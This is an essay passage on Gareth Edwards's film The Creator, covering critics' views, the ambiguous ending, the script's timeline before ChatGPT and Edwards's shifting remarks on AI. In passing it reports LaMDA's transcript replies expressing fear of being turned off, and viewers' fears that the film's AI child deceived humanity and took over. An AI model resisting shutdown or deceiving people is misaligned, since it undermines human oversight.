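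The film gives only Harun's word that a programming mistake set off the warhead, and he is fighting in the war. The Objective Standard's *The Creator, Directed by Gareth Edwards* objects that Joshua never questions or investigates the claim. The explanation is also less reassuring than Harun seems to think. If a programming mistake can set off a nuclear warhead, people have a decent reason to be nervous about AI, even if no robot meant them harm.

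Several critics found different faults with the film. Inverse's review compared it to *District 9* (2009), in which stranded aliens stand for an oppressed minority, and found its message more muddled and "frankly troubling". Chang, in *Did AI Write This Film*, also called the film muddled and described it as a "sincere but soggy plea for human-robot harmony". It also bothered him that the film equates Asians with advanced technology. That equation is awkward in a story about the other, because the robots stand in for people like the villagers next to them.

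The essay *Skin Deep* makes nearly the opposite complaint to the one about Alphie's powers, arguing that the film has "no actual AI", only robots who look, talk and act like us. They farm with hoes and oxen, and the police robots squint down the sights of their rifles. Edwards would probably agree with the description, since he had gone to such trouble to make the robots humanlike. Robots who behave like people suit a film about prejudice, but they are much less useful for exploring what a real artificial mind might do.

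Edwards recalled in Film Stories' *Director Gareth Edwards on how he filmed its ending* (2025) that people in the edit suite "got scared" by the ending and asked whether he was trying to say that AI would take over. Friends and family at early screenings found "a bit of sinisterness" in it, according to Bui. Some wondered whether Alphie had tricked humanity, and whether her triumph was the beginning of the end.

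In 2023 Edwards told TheWrap that he personally saw a happy ending, but that he liked the balance between interpretations and left it up to the audience. Two years later he was firmer. He told Film Stories that Alphie is innocent and "hasn't learned to hate everything", that her innocence wins out over prejudice, and that "empathy and kindness will win". When Lucasfilm asked whether the film was his statement on AI, he had similarly said it was his statement on any conflict, because humans evolved to fight the other tribe for the watering hole and have to stop themselves and consider the other side. Clyne told The Credits that the film is less about fear of AI than about "somebody who may not look just like you".

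There is no reason to doubt that they meant this, and it holds up well as an account of how humans treat the ordinary simulants. But it does little to address the fear of the people in the edit suite, who had watched the only weapon capable of opposing Alphie fall out of the sky. Edwards's answer was that she is kind. A minority deserves to live in peace without having to prove it is kind, but if one child can control all the world's machines, a great deal depends on her staying kind. When Bui asked Edwards what happens after the credits, he said he didn't know.

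## A script written before ChatGPT

Edwards had already filmed Alphie's triumph when OpenAI released ChatGPT, six months after the main shoot ended and ten months before the film opened. Audiences therefore judged Alphie with knowledge of a technology that Edwards had never seen when he wrote her.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Edwards starts writing, by his own account |
| About 2019 | He finishes a first draft |
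| November 2019 | He signs with the production company New Regency to write and direct |
| 2020 | He and Weitz start work together |
| Autumn 2021 | Pre-production begins in Thailand |
| 17 January to 30 May 2022 | Main shoot |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 29 September 2023 | The film opens in North America |

The early dates are the least certain. Edwards repeated the 2018 date to del Barco, and to the Los Angeles Times and Looper, where he called the AI of that time "a distant dream" like flying cars. He gave all these interviews to publicize the film's release, so they amount to one recollection. *Gareth Edwards says The Creator now "feels more like a documentary"* (Graham, 2023) gives 2020, which is probably when Weitz joined.

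The actors had performed the script by the end of May 2022, so the evidence for the script's date depends little on Edwards's memory. He could still change a surprising amount after that, because he left most of the science fiction design until last. The main exceptions were a few scenes aboard NOMAD. According to Holben, the crew shot these over five days on a stage surrounded by LED screens, so the backgrounds had to be ready in advance.

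When ChatGPT appeared, Edwards could not easily alter what his actors had said and done, but he could still cut scenes and rewrite any narration. He hasn't described changing anything because of ChatGPT.

### "Why would you ban AI?"

The studio's main objection to the script dates from well before all this. Edwards told Den of Geek that everyone who read the first draft asked, "But why would you ban A.I.?", as it sounded to them like an amazing tool. He told del Barco that he got this note when he first pitched the film. He was still working on the problem in pre-production, so he seems to have faced it from about 2019 to the end of 2021.

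People put up with a lot of harm from technology they find useful, as Edwards told the Los Angeles Times. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, he said, and nobody gives them up. He thought that only something "absolutely horrific on a Sept. 11 level" would make people think twice about AI. He said this in September 2023, so he may not have reasoned this way while writing the script, but it fits his solution, an explosion over Los Angeles that kills nearly a million people. He chose the city partly because he lives there and was afraid he would have to shoot a lot of the material on his own.

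Edwards told Den of Geek that he and his colleagues worked very hard to explain in the first ten minutes why AI might be bad. The film opens with a mock newsreel, in which a cheerful narrator announces that "the next marvelous advancement in robotics is artificial intelligence". The bomb and then the ban on AI follow. Edwards told Goldman that he used black-and-white, archival-looking footage to make viewers feel they were seeing the past, perhaps twenty or thirty years ago, although the film is set in the future. He admitted that the mixture of old and new technology had no real logic.

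The newsreel is a good answer to the note because Edwards uses it to concede the studio's point. People in the film's world did think AI was an amazing tool, but they banned it anyway once they believed it had destroyed a city. The plot works even if they were wrong, so Edwards could have Harun dispute the story later.

By the time the film came out, Edwards thought the problem he had been solving no longer existed. He told the Los Angeles Times that the "default setting" of everyone entering the cinema was now "This is not good for society." He told Den of Geek that people arrived hating AI and watched "with their arms crossed".

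Edwards told BFI that this gave the film a "strange power", which was good for "the journey of the story". The story starts on the American side and gradually brings the audience round to the robots. For that to work, viewers have to distrust AI at the beginning, and in 2023 many of them already did. Their distrust makes the reversal bigger if it succeeds, but it may also keep some viewers from being won over at all, a possibility he doesn't discuss.

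He was guessing about the audience's mood, and he may have exaggerated it. People can also dislike AI without wanting to ban it. Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that even the Hollywood unions, then in dispute with the studios over AI, wanted consent and compensation rather than a ban. The studio's question was therefore still fair in 2023, and the film still needed the bomb to explain why AI would be banned.

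Without telling anyone, Edwards also pasted the first sequence of the screenplay into ChatGPT and asked what happened in the film. It gave four suggestions, one of which was "spot-on". He didn't know whether this meant that ChatGPT was brilliant or that he was a terrible writer. Having four guesses made a match more likely, but he still found the result unnerving.

### The Google transcript

Edwards first felt that reality was catching up with his film before ChatGPT came out. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was driving to set one morning when he saw on his phone that someone had sent him a story about a Google employee who had leaked a conversation with an AI. He read the entire transcript and was "completely blown away", because it felt like a conscious being. When he retold the story to Lucasfilm in early 2024, he remembered thinking, "This feels alive."

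Edwards doesn't name the employee or the AI, but he is almost certainly talking about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, the company's experimental system for building chatbots. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient and published a transcript edited together from several conversations. In one passage, LaMDA's replies describe a deep fear of being turned off and liken it to death. Google rejected Lemoine's conclusion. The transcript distracted Edwards, probably because his hero has to decide whether to switch off a robot child.

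The *Washington Post* broke the story on 11 June 2022, and Lemoine posted the transcript the same day, but the main shoot had finished on 30 May. Seastrom (2024), in *On Location of 'The Creator' with ILM's Andrew Roberts*, also says that production wrapped "around May of 2022", and places the scenes at Pinewood Studios in England near the end of the main shoot. Edwards should therefore no longer have been driving to set by the time he could have read the transcript.

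Edwards may have been filming again by then. In *Oren Soffer and Greig Fraser ASC ACS / The Creator*, Mottram reports that a small unit went to Nepal, Japan and Cambodia after the main shoot, where a second-unit cinematographer filmed backgrounds. Mottram doesn't date the trip or say whether Edwards went. Edwards did praise Washington to BFI for being committed to "going to the Himalayas and Cambodia and everywhere else", though he may only have meant that Washington was willing to go. If Washington did act in those places, Edwards was presumably there to direct him, and could have been on his way to a set in mid-June.

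The drive may also be a later addition, since it appears in neither of two accounts Edwards gave in July 2023. In *Rogue One's Gareth Edwards on His Sci-fi Epic, The Creator*, he told Fowler that people were texting him articles during filming about "some guy" who had left Google and thought its AI was sentient. He told Graham only that such stories broke "as we were filming". The part about leaving doesn't quite fit June 2022 either, because Lemoine was then on paid leave and Google did not fire him until late July.

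The *Post* story appeared less than two weeks after the shoot ended, and Edwards could easily have misdated a text message by that much after more than four months of filming. The mismatch matters little to the film's history because, even if he did read the transcript on the way to a late shoot, he had already written the script and filmed nearly all of it.

### Fifty years too late

Edwards told Graham that the film's timing was "a total fluke", and told Fowler that he would love to take credit for releasing it in 2023 but couldn't. He had not expected to live to see AI that could converse as convincingly as HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He told Graham that what started as science fiction "now feels more like a documentary".

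That is true of one part of the film. Edwards told Graham that any story with AI in it raises questions such as whether the robots are real, how anyone would know, and whether they want to be turned off. By 2023, anyone with a browser could have a conversation that raised the first two. But most of the film takes place among robots that farm, pray and bring up children in villages, and no such robots existed.

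He also regretted setting the film in 2070. He told the Los Angeles Times that reading the Google transcript made him realise he had been "an idiot" not to pick "2024 or something", and he made the same joke to Goldman about 2023. He hates naming a year in science fiction because it is bound to be wrong. For The Creator, he wanted a future close enough to the present that he could film in real places and change only about 20% of what was there, a trick he credits to George Lucas. The date was not really a forecast, especially since the film is set in an alternate history.

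Later in the interview with Goldman, Edwards gave a good reason to keep the 2070 date. He distinguished ChatGPT from "an actual consciousness with its own desires and wants". He thought such a consciousness might arrive sooner than anyone anticipated, but that people's immediate worry was about an incredible tool they would have to handle carefully, like a gun or a car. The simulants clearly have desires of their own, so if Edwards was right about ChatGPT, they were still in the future in 2023, and 2070 was as good a guess as any for when they would arrive.

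The distinction also weakens his idea that the public mood helped the story. Viewers worried about ChatGPT were mostly worried about a tool and what companies might do with it, whereas the film is meant to persuade them to give up a prejudice against a kind of person. A viewer could be moved by Alphie and still be just as worried about their job.

Edwards did not always keep the two apart. In the same month he told the Los Angeles Times that, with ChatGPT, "you really feel someone is there talking back to you". He was describing a feeling rather than a belief about what ChatGPT is, but the film depends on the difficulty of telling one from the other. He also said that if he were writing the film now it would be "quite a different situation". When the interviewer asked how, Edwards replied that he was not personally more frightened of AI than before, and he never said what he would change.

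### What he has said since

Edwards told Looper in September 2023 that anyone who makes predictions about AI will look like an idiot within a year, or even six months, so the dates of his own remarks matter.

During the release, Edwards was hopeful about AI but had reservations. In July 2023 he told Fowler that image generators such as Midjourney were already very good and would soon produce moving images. He hoped people would be able to make a film in their bedroom without $200 million, but wondered whether *Star Wars* would still be special if everyone could make it. For *The Creator*, he had tried using a company that specialises in AI-generated music to imitate Hans Zimmer. The results were decent, but he hired Zimmer. By September he had also visited leading AI people at several technology companies and found them fairly optimistic but not certain. He told the Los Angeles Times that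 the situation was like Russian roulette in which five of the bullets win you the lottery and one kills you, and added, "It looks like they're going to gamble anyway."

Around the film's home release at the end of 2023, Edwards went further with Kadner in *Q&A with Director Gareth Edwards*. He said AI's jokes were terrible for now, but he expected that it would probably make something people would consider art at some point, and he didn't mind. He argued that beauty doesn't need a human author, since a valley at sunset can move you although nobody made it. He imagined a room full of people in headphones, crying at the greatest song they had ever heard, which an AI had written, and said he would be among the first to put the headphones on.

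He was less impressed in the summer of 2025. In an interview that Film Stories published while his next film, *Jurassic World Rebirth*, was in cinemas, he said there was "a concrete limit at the moment" to getting anything truly creative out of ChatGPT. He compared it to wanting to roll a six and getting the average of all the rolls, which he put at three. He said it lacked human emotions and taste and couldn't tell good from bad, but added that it was hard to know what would come next.

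The complaint about averages contrasts with what he had told Kadner. In 2023 he liked AI because it was unpredictable. Ordinary computers gave back exactly what he put in, but Midjourney sometimes produced something crazy that he would never have thought of, much as bad weather or a stray dog could improve a scene on location. He may have been talking about two different products, one that made pictures and one that wrote text.

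By 2026 he was enjoying the craziness again. At AI on the Lot, an Amazon event in Culver City, he said that AI might be as important a tool as the camera. BANG Premier's *Gareth Edwards 'excited' about AI's impact on movies* (2026) dates the event to 28 May. According to Gizmodo's *'Star Wars' and 'Jurassic World' Director Gareth Edwards Is All for AI*, he still thought that AI had "no taste whatsoever", but he called it a genius at helping and likened it to a second-unit director who is "a billionaire on acid". He said it was "only good for iteration and discovering what the movie should be", and that filmmakers should then make the film themselves. He added that anybody who claims to know exactly what will happen over the next five years "is just a liar".
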